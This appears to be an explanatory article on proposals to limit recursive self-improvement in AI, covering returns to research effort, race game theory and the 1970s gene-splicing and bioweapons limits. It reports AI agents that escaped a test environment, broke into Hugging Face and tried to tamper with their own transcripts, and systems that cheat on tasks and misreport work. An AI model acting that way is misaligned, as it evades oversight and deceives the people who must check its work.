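# Limiting recursive self-improvement in AI: self-imposed and binding limits under competition

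## What recursive self-improvement is and why it is singled out for limits

Recursive self-improvement in artificial intelligence (AI) is a process in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then help build the next. Companies that develop frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, already use them to write code and run experiments for later models. Some researchers, company heads and governments want to limit this process, while others consider such limits unnecessary, unenforceable or harmful. A limit can be voluntary, meaning that a developer sets it for itself and can withdraw it, or binding, meaning that an outside authority can enforce it against a developer or a state.

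The term "recursive self-improvement" covers cases ranging from AI-assisted AI research, in which people direct the research and AI systems do part of the work, to full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement. Researchers disagree about whether either would set off an intelligence explosion, a rapid, accelerating rise in AI capability driven by AI systems improving AI. A forum post, *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, distinguishes another sense, in which a system redesigns itself while keeping its memories and goals. The debate over limits mostly concerns the possibility that AI systems will take over the work of the people who develop AI.

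### From Good's argument to current practice

The mathematician I. J. Good set out the idea in talks in 1962 and 1963, and then in a paper often dated to 1965, although the volume containing it is dated 1966. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Current writers usually call this superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual work.

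Good's conclusion does not follow from his premises alone. A machine may be able to design a better machine, but progress could still slow if each improvement is harder to make than the last. Good also started from a machine that already surpassed people at everything, whereas today's systems do some parts of research well and others badly.

In rough outline, the current loop begins when a developer trains a model. The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns from very large amounts of data. Staff then put the model to work inside the company (internal deployment), often before any public release. Many copies run at once, writing code, testing changes to the training method and analysing the results. Changes that work go into the next model. If that model is better at research, staff give it a larger share of the work, and the cycle repeats.

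Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe this loop in detail in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They expect AI systems to automate most AI research and development (R&D) within a few years, and possibly all of it. They consider an intelligence explosion a serious possibility but do not predict one. The paper's 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz. Pachocki, Clark and Horvitz signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report. The paper became news on 28 September 2026, when Olson (2026) covered it in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*.

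They concentrate on software: algorithms, data, code and research methods. A company can use a better model in its own research almost at once, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. AI systems that do research are also easy to copy. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough capacity to produce about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) each day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which they treat as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, though this could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. Frontier companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI researcher would cost no more to run than current models do, and it includes capacity that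 now serves customers.

Nothing of that kind exists yet. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports that AI systems' share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. It also reports that AI systems completed 26% of its R&D work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. These are the company's own figures. Chan and colleagues repeat them and also note that current systems sometimes depart from instructions, cheat on tasks and misreport their work.

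### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who works at OpenAI but was giving his own views, proposed in November 2026 that people distinguish two kinds of recursive self-improvement, which he called weak and strong recursion. Weak recursion occurs when a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron, railways carried the materials for further railways, and programmers write software with software. Strong recursion occurs when a technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor on its own, and Ball knows of no historical case. He sees ample evidence of weak recursion at the AI companies but almost none of strong recursion, because he suspects that people still specify most of the tasks the models perform.

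Weak recursion corresponds to AI-assisted AI research, and strong recursion to full recursive self-improvement. The distinction helps clarify the discussion, but it does not mark the point at which progress starts to speed up further progress. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models a whole research organisation and includes its staff, computers and evaluation procedures in the feedback loop. In his model, the organisation can amplify its own progress even while people do much of the work, provided they evaluate and integrate the AI systems' contributions efficiently. A highly autonomous system adds little to further progress if its results keep failing evaluation. Ball concedes a similar point. He thinks weak recursion alone could bring faster gains over the coming year than any so far, along with higher risks in fields such as cryptography and chemical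 design.

### The condition for acceleration

Better AI adds to research effort, but further improvements get harder to find. Which effect is stronger depends on a number, r, that researchers call the returns to research effort. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* explains r in terms of doublings. For AI, r is the number of times software capability doubles each time the total research effort put into the field so far doubles.

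Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, so that effort rises in step with software capability. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* bases its simulation on this assumption and holds computing power fixed. Cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) for capability to double, so each doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. But the systems are also twice as capable after each doubling and supply effort twice as fast, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

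| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the fifth doubling if the first takes 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | about 1.35 times | about 15 months |
| 1 | the same | 4.5 months |
| 1.5 | about 0.79 times | about 1.8 months |

The starting value of 4.5 months is the estimate Chan and colleagues use for how often software advances now double training efficiency. If r is below 1, progress continues but slows. If r is above 1, progress accelerates for as long as r stays there. That acceleration must eventually end, because at r = 1.5 an endless series of doublings would fit into 22 months, which physical limits rule out.

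*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) provides the main measurements of r, with central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. Two of the three 90% intervals extend well below 1, and one of these runs from 0.38 to 2.71. Using averages of the central estimates, Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation.

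In that calculation, each doubling takes 0.76 times as long as the last, a sharper acceleration than the formula above gives for the same r (about 0.82). The results differ because Chan and colleagues have the pace of discovery rise with the 1.4th power of the workforce, while in the simple formula it rises in proportion. Twice as many researchers would then make discoveries about 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's remark that extra researchers duplicate one another's efforts. The exponent may be too high because, as the paper acknowledges, the data come from years when computing power grew along with the number of researchers, so the estimates may credit researchers with gains that came from computing power. Accounting for other omissions, such as improvements made after pretraining, would raise the estimate of r.

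Scarce computing power lowers r. Researchers need chips to test ideas, and if the number of AI researchers doubles while the stock of chips stays fixed, each has half as many to work with. According to an automated summary of Ho and Whitfill's article on the Effective Altruism Forum, r falls by a factor of about three, assuming computing power has about two thirds of the weight in producing progress. That would lower central estimates of r from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6, and progress would not accelerate. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed because nobody knows whether experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs or whether small experiments can substitute for large ones.

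Slow experiments also lower r, since effort spent waiting for results discovers nothing, and they limit the speed of the loop. A large training run can take three months or more. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth cannot become infinite in finite time unless the time each loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. Burtsev calculates the speed limit using the ratio of the feedback from better AI to the rate at which research gets harder. When this ratio is above 1, gains grow from one development cycle to the next. With a ratio of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, his formula implies that a small gain would take at least ten months to double, however large the workforce. But Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue that the cycle could shorten, because better algorithms have made training runs and experiments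 more efficient in the past.

There is less disagreement about the current situation. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that historical estimates do not support self-sustaining acceleration when research labour stays fixed. Such acceleration would require additional feedback, such as AI systems doing research themselves. Chan and colleagues judge that the gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed to trigger an explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

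### The argument for limits and its critics

The case for limits has four premises: automated research would move faster than humans could review it, flaws would pass from a model to its successor, whoever leads would gather too much power, and stopping would get harder the longer it was delayed. Not all of these depend on an intelligence explosion, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

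Speed matters most where defences depend on the physical world. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could accelerate the design of both viruses and vaccines, but viruses spread by themselves, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer vaccines. Safety reviews inside companies would come under similar pressure. At the tenfold pace in Chan and colleagues' calculation, AI would progress as much during a five-week review as it now does in a year.

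Salvaggio doubts that the measured gains point toward recursive self-improvement. Developers now train models heavily on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as coding and mathematics, and models improve on tests of the same kind. METR, an independent evaluator, estimates that Anthropic's models have lately improved at about twice the earlier rate, but this estimate also concerns well-specified tasks. Research often lacks such a check. Salvaggio cites an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers and asked the papers' human authors to grade the results. The agents managed the engineering but persisted with approaches that had plainly failed. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, an online essay, adds that bottlenecks in research and deployment are structural and that faster model development does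 not remove them.

Both objections weaken the case for an explosion more than they weaken the worry about review. Reviewers fall behind as soon as the work grows faster than their capacity to check it, and even a doubling might be enough. Falling behind may or may not be dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) notes that a widening gap between what AI can do and what people can control does not prove control inadequate, because safeguards may have margin to spare. Conversely, a constant gap may already be unsafe.

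The worry about inherited flaws is that researchers who take less part in AI development will lose both the chance to notice faults and the expertise to fix them. A misaligned model, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, could then corrupt the development of its successors. Chan and colleagues cite the Hugging Face incident as a warning about containment. OpenAI was testing roughly 1,200 agents on cyber security tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some of them coordinated through a makeshift message board, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. The incident is good evidence that agents can get outside their intended environment and try to hide it. The claim that flaws can pass from one generation of models to the next still rests on reasoning, since the incident provides no evidence for it.

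If Salvaggio is right, flawed loops would tend to degrade on their own. Copies of one model share the same training, and without varied input their outputs converge, much as a microphone near its own loudspeaker ends up producing noise. This argument applies only to faults that make a model worse at its job. If developers select models by test scores, a fault that doesn't lower those scores would persist. Ball objects to a ban on using AI in AI research because developers rely on AI to monitor agents, strengthen security and study the inner workings of models, so a ban would remove tools for catching such faults. But according to Chan and colleagues, nobody yet knows how to use AI systems reliably for oversight, and recent generations have become harder to oversee.

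Chan and colleagues argue that rival states, companies and arms of government can restrain one another only as long as none of them is far cleverer and more effective than the rest. Rapid recursive self-improvement could turn a modest lead into a decisive one, and rivals who foresaw this might make threats or act pre-emptively. Diffusion offers some protection. Edwards and Emberson, whom Chan and colleagues cite, estimated that openly available models were about four months behind the best closed ones in May 2026. But if the leaders moved ten times faster and the delay stayed at four months, followers would trail by more than three years of progress at today's rate.

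Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison (2026) quoted in June, has the same fear but reaches the opposite policy conclusion. He argues that the company with the top-ranked model adds to the imbalance when it keeps that model for its own frontier research. Anyone who wanted to slow recursive self-improvement should therefore, in his view, bar that company from using the model for that research and give everyone else access. Howard himself does not want a slowdown and would rather make the technology as widely available as possible. Chan and colleagues warn that limits can also concentrate power, because a badly designed rule could let a government hold back every company except a favoured one.

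The last premise is that limits are harder to impose late, because legal and institutional safeguards can take years to build and rivals add pressure to keep going. Burtsev's model gives this premise some support, because a self-amplifying process looks like ordinary progress just after it crosses the threshold. The model also shows how a limit could go wrong. Money and computing power can produce rapid progress without self-amplification, so a rule triggered by speed alone might stop the wrong kind of progress. Several companies that share tools, ideas and staff may cross the threshold together even if none would cross it alone, so a limit on one of them could leave the wider loop running. Amplification may also fade without intervention as the remaining research problems get harder.

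Ball's main objection is that limits may penalise the ordinary use of AI to improve AI, which has been routine for years. He compares this danger to the climate movement, which he thinks moved from opposing carbon emissions to distrusting energy use in general. The capabilities that raise risks in chemistry, biology and software security could also lead to new materials, medicines and fixes for old vulnerabilities, and a ban would forfeit those benefits. Ball's employer is among the companies that such limits would bind, which is a reason to check his argument but not to dismiss it. He does support laws that keep people in actual control of AI development, as well as outside evaluators inside the largest companies, audits and disclosure of incidents.

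Chan and colleagues ask for much of the same. They want companies to report how much of their research AI systems perform and how fast those systems improve, and they want governments to prepare emergency plans. They also ask policymakers to consider further-reaching measures, including caps on how much capabilities may rise in a given period, powers to pause particular research workloads in data centres, and isolated environments for some automated research. They differ from Ball mainly over whether weak recursion, with people still in charge, could ever justify a limit on pace. Weak recursion would satisfy a rule that people must stay in control but would still be subject to a cap on capability growth.

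### What AI researchers told interviewers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 of the 182 researchers the team invited. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven participants worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits. The team found seven participants through published work on the subject, eight through conference workshops and ten through contacts and recommendations. Field alone identified the themes, and the team used Claude to sort participants' positions into categories.

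Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Their reasons included that it would amplify other risks (18 transcripts), that development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it (17), and concentration of power (six). Only two participants clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, although 16 transcripts contain technical doubts about explosive growth. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. According to the paper's abstract, 17 of the 25 expected companies to keep their best research models for internal use, but the results section gives the figure as half of the 20 who clearly addressed the question.

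The 25 interviewees were not randomly sampled, and recruitment favoured people who had already thought about the subject, so the counts cannot be generalised to the profession. The interviews also predate most of the automation that Anthropic reported in 2026.

Participants disagreed about red lines, which are limits that developers or states agree must not be crossed. A red line needs a threshold, a stated level of capability or speed of progress at which the rule takes effect. One forecasting researcher thought that the more concrete the threshold, the less it has to do with the danger that prompted it. A test score is easy to check but may mean little, while "autonomous self-improvement" describes the feared danger but is very hard to measure. Others worried that a line could block useful work if drawn too early, or be useless when people needed it if drawn too late. One company researcher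 expected any near-term threshold to look "pretty silly" in hindsight.

Almost all participants favoured some form of transparency, and five clearly preferred it to fixed thresholds, often without being asked directly. They suggested mandatory reports on research automation and more visibility into internal deployment. Some of the bleakest comments on red lines were about verification, the means by which others can check that a limit is being kept. One researcher at a frontier company expected that getting developers to prove their compliance would be "a nightmare", and some participants thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or more surveillance than they could justify.

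## Why developers who want to slow down may keep racing

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that this would be better for the world but said that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take the exchange as a sign that each company would rather slow down, but only if its rivals do too. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps to work out when such companies will slow down and when they will race.

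### A two-company example

The numbers in this example are invented. Two companies are equally far along, and each must slow down or race. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 0.2 to the loser, and a disaster leaves both with 0. If both slow down, they have equal odds of winning and the risk of disaster is 5%. If only one races, it wins 90% of the time and the risk is 20%. If both race, the odds are equal again and the risk is 30%.

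A company's expected payoff is the chance of avoiding disaster multiplied by the average value of winning and losing, weighted by the probability of each. In this example, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0.2. When both companies slow down, the chance of avoiding disaster is 95% and each company is equally likely to win or lose if disaster is avoided, so each expects 0.95 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.57. If only one races, the chance of avoiding disaster falls to 80%, but the racer's chance of winning if disaster is avoided rises to 90%, so its expected payoff rises to 0.8 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.736.

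| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A 0.57, B 0.57 | A 0.224, B 0.736 |
| A races | A 0.736, B 0.224 | A 0.42, B 0.42 |

A does better by racing whether B slows down (0.736 against 0.57) or races (0.42 against 0.224). B faces the same choice, so both race and each ends up with 0.42, when each could have had 0.57 if both had slowed down. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither defected. Trust does not solve it, because a company certain that its rival will slow down still gains 0.166 by racing.

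So far, a disaster has been counted as no worse for a company than ending up with nothing. Suppose instead that each company loses D in a disaster, measured in the same units. If the rival slows down, racing brings the gain of 0.166 but adds 15 percentage points of disaster risk, so slowing down is better once D exceeds about 1.11. If the rival races, racing too brings a gain of 0.196 and adds 10 points of risk, so slowing down is better only once D exceeds 1.96.

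| Cost of disaster, D | Best choice for each company | What would get both to slow down |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.11 | Race, whatever the rival does | A penalty on racing |
| 1.11 to 1.96 | Do what the rival does | Assurance that the rival is slowing down |
| Above 1.96 | Slow down, whatever the rival does | Belief in the danger |

When D is between 1.11 and 1.96, the companies are in an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt. Each prefers to slow down if the other does, and to race if the other races. At a D of 1.5, a company should slow down if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to do so, while at 1.2 the threshold is 84%.

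When D is 0, only an outside penalty changes the result. A penalty above 0.196 makes slowing down the best choice whatever the rival does. A penalty between 0.166 and 0.196 turns the dilemma into an assurance game, in which slowing down is best only if the rival slows down too. A fairly weak law could therefore also work if combined with good verification.

Whether a slowdown needs law, assurance or persuasion therefore depends on what the companies believe about the danger, and they may disagree. If one company puts D at 1.5 and the other at 0, the second will race regardless, and the first will then race too. D also covers only what a company stands to lose, so the public, which bears most of the harm, could have good reason to want a limit long before either company does.

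### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race

The companies in the example can only race or slow down. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that each choose how much safety to give up. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute first issued the paper as a report, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016.

"Racing to the Precipice" models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 it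 values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The larger µ is, the more the race depends on capability rather than on skipping precautions.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. When nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in those cases the change adds ε to the risk of disaster. Gain and loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, so the equilibrium safety level is s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

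Under the formula, two teams take complete precautions when µ = 2 and enmity is full. Five teams choose a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. If enmity falls by half, the risk with five teams drops to 20%. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that merging teams and building trust between them would usually make the race safer.

Their more surprising result is that information can raise the risk. For two teams with µ = 2 and full enmity, the risk of disaster is zero when neither team knows any capability, 33% when each knows only its own, and 42% when both know both. In the last case the leader only has to stay ahead of the runner-up, so it sets its safety level at Δ/e, where Δ is its lead. A narrow lead leaves little room for precautions, and with public information the leader knows exactly how narrow its lead is. But when µ and enmity are both low, public information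 can be safer than private information. And if teams know only their own capability and µ is high, adding teams lowers the risk, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team rarely wins against many others.

In the model, a disaster can never be worse for a team than the success of its most hated rival, which rules out the possibility that mattered most in the two-company example. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) removes that restriction. It also reduces the choice to racing, which carries a 15% chance of disaster if the racer wins, or pausing, which carries none. The preprint is about states, but the calculation applies to any two rivals.

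Suppose the rivals are level, the winner takes everything, and a given lead leaves little doubt about who would win. Under the formulas, a developer whose rival pauses should pause too if a disaster would be more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the rival races, the threshold rises to about 8.9 times, because pausing alone gives up nearly all chance of winning. Between those thresholds, assurance that the rival will pause would be enough to make pausing worthwhile.

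### Conitzer's game on starting recursive self-improvement

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) applies the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement itself. At an October 2026 meeting held by the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, Conitzer, a game theorist, was in a working group that tried to list when it would make sense to go ahead with it. Some people there called the situation a prisoner's dilemma and others disagreed, so he wrote down a game to see what determines whether it is one.

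In Conitzer's model, two players each decide whether to press a button that starts recursive self-improvement. Pressing it gives only that player a benefit of 1 but does expected damage r to each of them. Conitzer first assumes that the damage adds up, so two processes do 2r. He then assumes that two processes do the same expected damage as one, which would be the case if such a process either always ends in catastrophe or never does, and nobody knows which.

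| Risk, r | If the risks add up | If they do not add up |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Both press and each gains 1/2 | Both press and each gains 3/4 |
| 3/4 | Both press and each loses 1/2 | Both press and each gains 1/4 |
| 3/2 | Neither presses | Both press and each loses 1/2, or neither presses |

The players face a prisoner's dilemma in only one of the six cases, when r is 3/4 and the risks add up. They are in an assurance game when r is 3/2 and the risks do not add up. Conitzer suspects that the truth lies between his two extremes. If a second process added half as much damage as the first, the players would face a prisoner's dilemma for r between 2/3 and 1 and an assurance game for r between 1 and 2. Above 2, neither would press the button.

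Conitzer compares the assurance case to two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If it is, a candle lit by either of them will burn the whole house down, so someone whose neighbour is already lighting candles may as well do the same. Neither would take the risk if they lived alone. Conitzer thinks only habit could lead people into this situation. The neighbours used to light tiny, harmless candles, and they carry on when the shops sell only large ones. AI companies may likewise expect one another to press ahead because they always have, although recursive self-improvement has changed the stakes.

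He admits that the button is a simplification. AI-assisted AI research has grown gradually, and no company has had to make a single decision to start it. He suggests that people could create such a decision by defining a clear red line.

Several other writers think the race is an assurance game. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call it a trust dilemma and argue that the dangers of superintelligence make cooperation the sound strategy as well as the preferred one. A forum post, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, calculates when a prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. If the benefit of winning is W and the harm from doom is K, this happens when the probability of doom reaches W/(W + K). The threshold is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, and 10% if doom is nine times as bad. Amodei and Elon Musk have both publicly put the probability at 10% or more.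 One reader replied that a leader who expects superintelligence to save him from ageing and death might value winning far more highly, which would raise the threshold.

In the post's model, the first superintelligence settles everything, so a second developer adds no risk. The two-company example assumes instead that a second racer raises the risk from 20% to 30%, which is the only reason a company that fears disaster enough will slow down alone. If the risk stayed at 20%, a company whose rival was racing would always do better to race too, however terrible the disaster. Persuading a company of the danger can therefore be enough to make it slow down alone only if it also believes that its own work adds to that danger.

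### When rivals can watch and respond

Real companies choose repeatedly whether to race or slow down. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that a repeated prisoner's dilemma can come to resemble a stag hunt, because players can reward cooperation and retaliate against defection.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change how fast they develop AI at any moment. A safety threshold, which could represent progress in alignment research, rises at a fixed rate g, slower than a company's top speed of 1. Whenever the more advanced company is above the threshold, a disaster can occur that permanently ends both companies' profits. A company's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's rises.

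The outcome then depends on the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes if the companies race. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), they cannot sustain a joint slow pace. If it is above (1 − g)α, permanent racing by both is not an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival never did. Between the two values, either joint racing or a joint slow pace can last. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. In the middle range, the threat of permanent racing sustains the slow pace. Each company goes slowly as long as the other does, and if either speeds up, both race forever.

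The threat works only if rivals can detect departures. When companies hide new capabilities until release, a cheat can build up a lead before its rival responds, and in the middle range a long enough delay makes pacing impossible. Internal deployment creates this kind of delay. Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, but in their model teams choose only once, so learning that the race is close can only tempt them to cut corners. Companies that can respond to each other can use the same information to punish cheating.

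Faster detection is not always better, however. In the earlier *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a company that stops can never restart, that its rival learns of the stop after a delay, and that either company might be unwilling ever to stop. Under these assumptions, each company prefers to stop second. When each has moderate trust that the other is willing to stop, faster detection can at first eliminate the outcome in which both stop immediately, because each loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. Even faster detection restores that outcome. When trust is low, both companies race until disaster.

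There is a little evidence on how people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. Unsafe choices also raised a player's own chance of a setback, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

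The two researchers predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum of 90% than at 60%, but they found no significant difference. Participants' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. The best predictor was the opponent's last move. People were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. Those who were behind also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead, although this result was significant in only one of the two fullest analyses of 338 participants. The researchers looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so the patterns need to be tested in a new experiment. The setback fell only on the player who took the risk, so the experiment does not show how people treat a disaster that would hit everyone.

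The size of the effect has only been calculated, not observed. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three companies between the point where AI automates machine learning engineering and the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race, they take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they follow a shared rule on the share of computing power that goes to research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%.

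Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of competition so that the companies race at that speed. The model therefore assumes the speed and shows what would have to be true for companies to race that fast. At that speed, one more month of delay would remove a large amount of risk. Impatience and each company's bearing only a third of the shared danger together explain less than a tenth of the companies' willingness to forgo that month. Competition for the prize has to explain the rest. If the three companies could finish in less than about 13 months, no strength of competition would reproduce the assumed behaviour.

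### What the models leave out

In Gan's model, companies care only about how the race ends, so customers have no influence on how fast they go. In reality, customers pay along the way. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings (2020)* accounts for this by having teams share a market in every round in proportion to their speed, which gives them a reason to race even if the final prize never comes. Customers could also discourage racing by leaving a company after an accident. A reputation for keeping promises also helps slow the race, because a rival that expects a company to slow down has more reason to slow down itself. This works only if outsiders can see whether the company kept its word.

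Liability would not raise D in the two-company example, because a disaster already leaves both companies with nothing for a court to collect. It can deter accidents that a company would survive. To deter larger ones, the company would have to pay beforehand, for example through compulsory insurance with higher premiums for companies that race. The higher premiums would work like the penalty on racing.

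Sharing safety research with rivals can make racing more attractive. For example, if the slower company shares research that cuts the risk created by a lone racer from 20% to 10%, the racer's payoff rises from 0.736 to 0.828, while the slower company's rises only from 0.224 to 0.252. Everyone is safer, but most of the private benefit goes to the racer. By contrast, companies in Gan's model that immediately published all their capabilities research would slow to the coordinated pace, because none could get ahead. Gan notes that real releases are late and incomplete, and also reach foreign rivals.

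### The case for a careful leader

A developer that thinks it is more careful than its rivals has another reason to race. If it slows down, someone less careful will probably win, whereas staying in front would let it use its lead to work on safety and help set the rules for everyone. Anthropic's safety policy has a clause about competitors that raises the same issue.

Parts of this argument are sound. Gan finds that one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public information, a larger lead increases safety. Roussel and colleagues find the same when one rival is ahead. With a moderate lead, the leader should pause whatever its rival does once the harm from a disaster would be about 1.4 times the value of winning. The rival will not pause, even if the leader does, until the harm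 would be about 3.6 times that value.

But the leader has to be much safer than its rival. In the two-company example, the risk is 20% if the careful company slows down and its rival races. Suppose that when both race, a win by the rival carries a 30% risk. If the two move equally fast and are equally likely to win, racing lowers the overall risk only if the careful company's own win carries a risk below 10%, less than a third of its rival's.

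The rival may also speed up in response. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race and that its benefits may be overestimated. Consistent with this, participants in the experiment took more risks after an opponent had done so. Each company can also believe that it is the careful one, and if both act on that belief, both will race regardless of which is right.

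The plan to use a lead for safety later also depends on the leader stopping in time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh show that a leader may do best to race briefly and then pause until its rival catches up. But if safety has fallen too far behind, waiting would mean too much lost growth and continued risk, so the leader races forever. The longer a developer races, the less reason it has to keep its promise to use its lead for safety.

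## Two earlier limits: the 1974 pause on gene splicing and the 1972 ban on biological weapons

In the 1970s, biologists and governments set limits on two kinds of biological work without knowing whether everyone else would stop. In 1974 a group of American scientists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain gene-splicing experiments, and as far as anyone knows they all did. In 1972 governments agreed to ban biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed the treaty but secretly violated it for two decades.

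### The call for a pause

Gene splicing, or recombinant DNA technology, joins DNA from different organisms and puts it into a living cell, usually a bacterium, which copies it. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into the bacterium *E. coli*. The microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, and Pollack feared that the experiment could spread a cancer-causing gene among people. Berg at first saw no real danger but suspended the work that winter, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025).

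Berg's laboratory lost its lead because of his decision. In 1972 Mertz and a colleague found a simple way to join pieces of DNA, but she destroyed the molecules she made with it and never put them into bacteria. Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) used the same technique on genes that did not come from tumour viruses. They got spliced DNA to multiply in bacteria in 1973 and later won legal recognition as the inventors. Yi concludes that the suspension had given them the opportunity. It also did not keep others away from tumour viruses. By 1974, according to Time's *Doomsday*, some of the scientists requesting plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry genes into bacteria, were planning the kind of experiment that Berg had given up.

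Berg and six colleagues met in April 1974, at the request of the US National Academy of Sciences, and decided to ask everyone to stop together. Their appeal, known as the Berg letter, appeared in *Science* on 26 July with 11 signatures, including those of Cohen and Boyer. In it, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists to defer two types of experiment:

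- making new plasmids that could give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to produce toxins, where those bacteria did not already have it
- linking DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself

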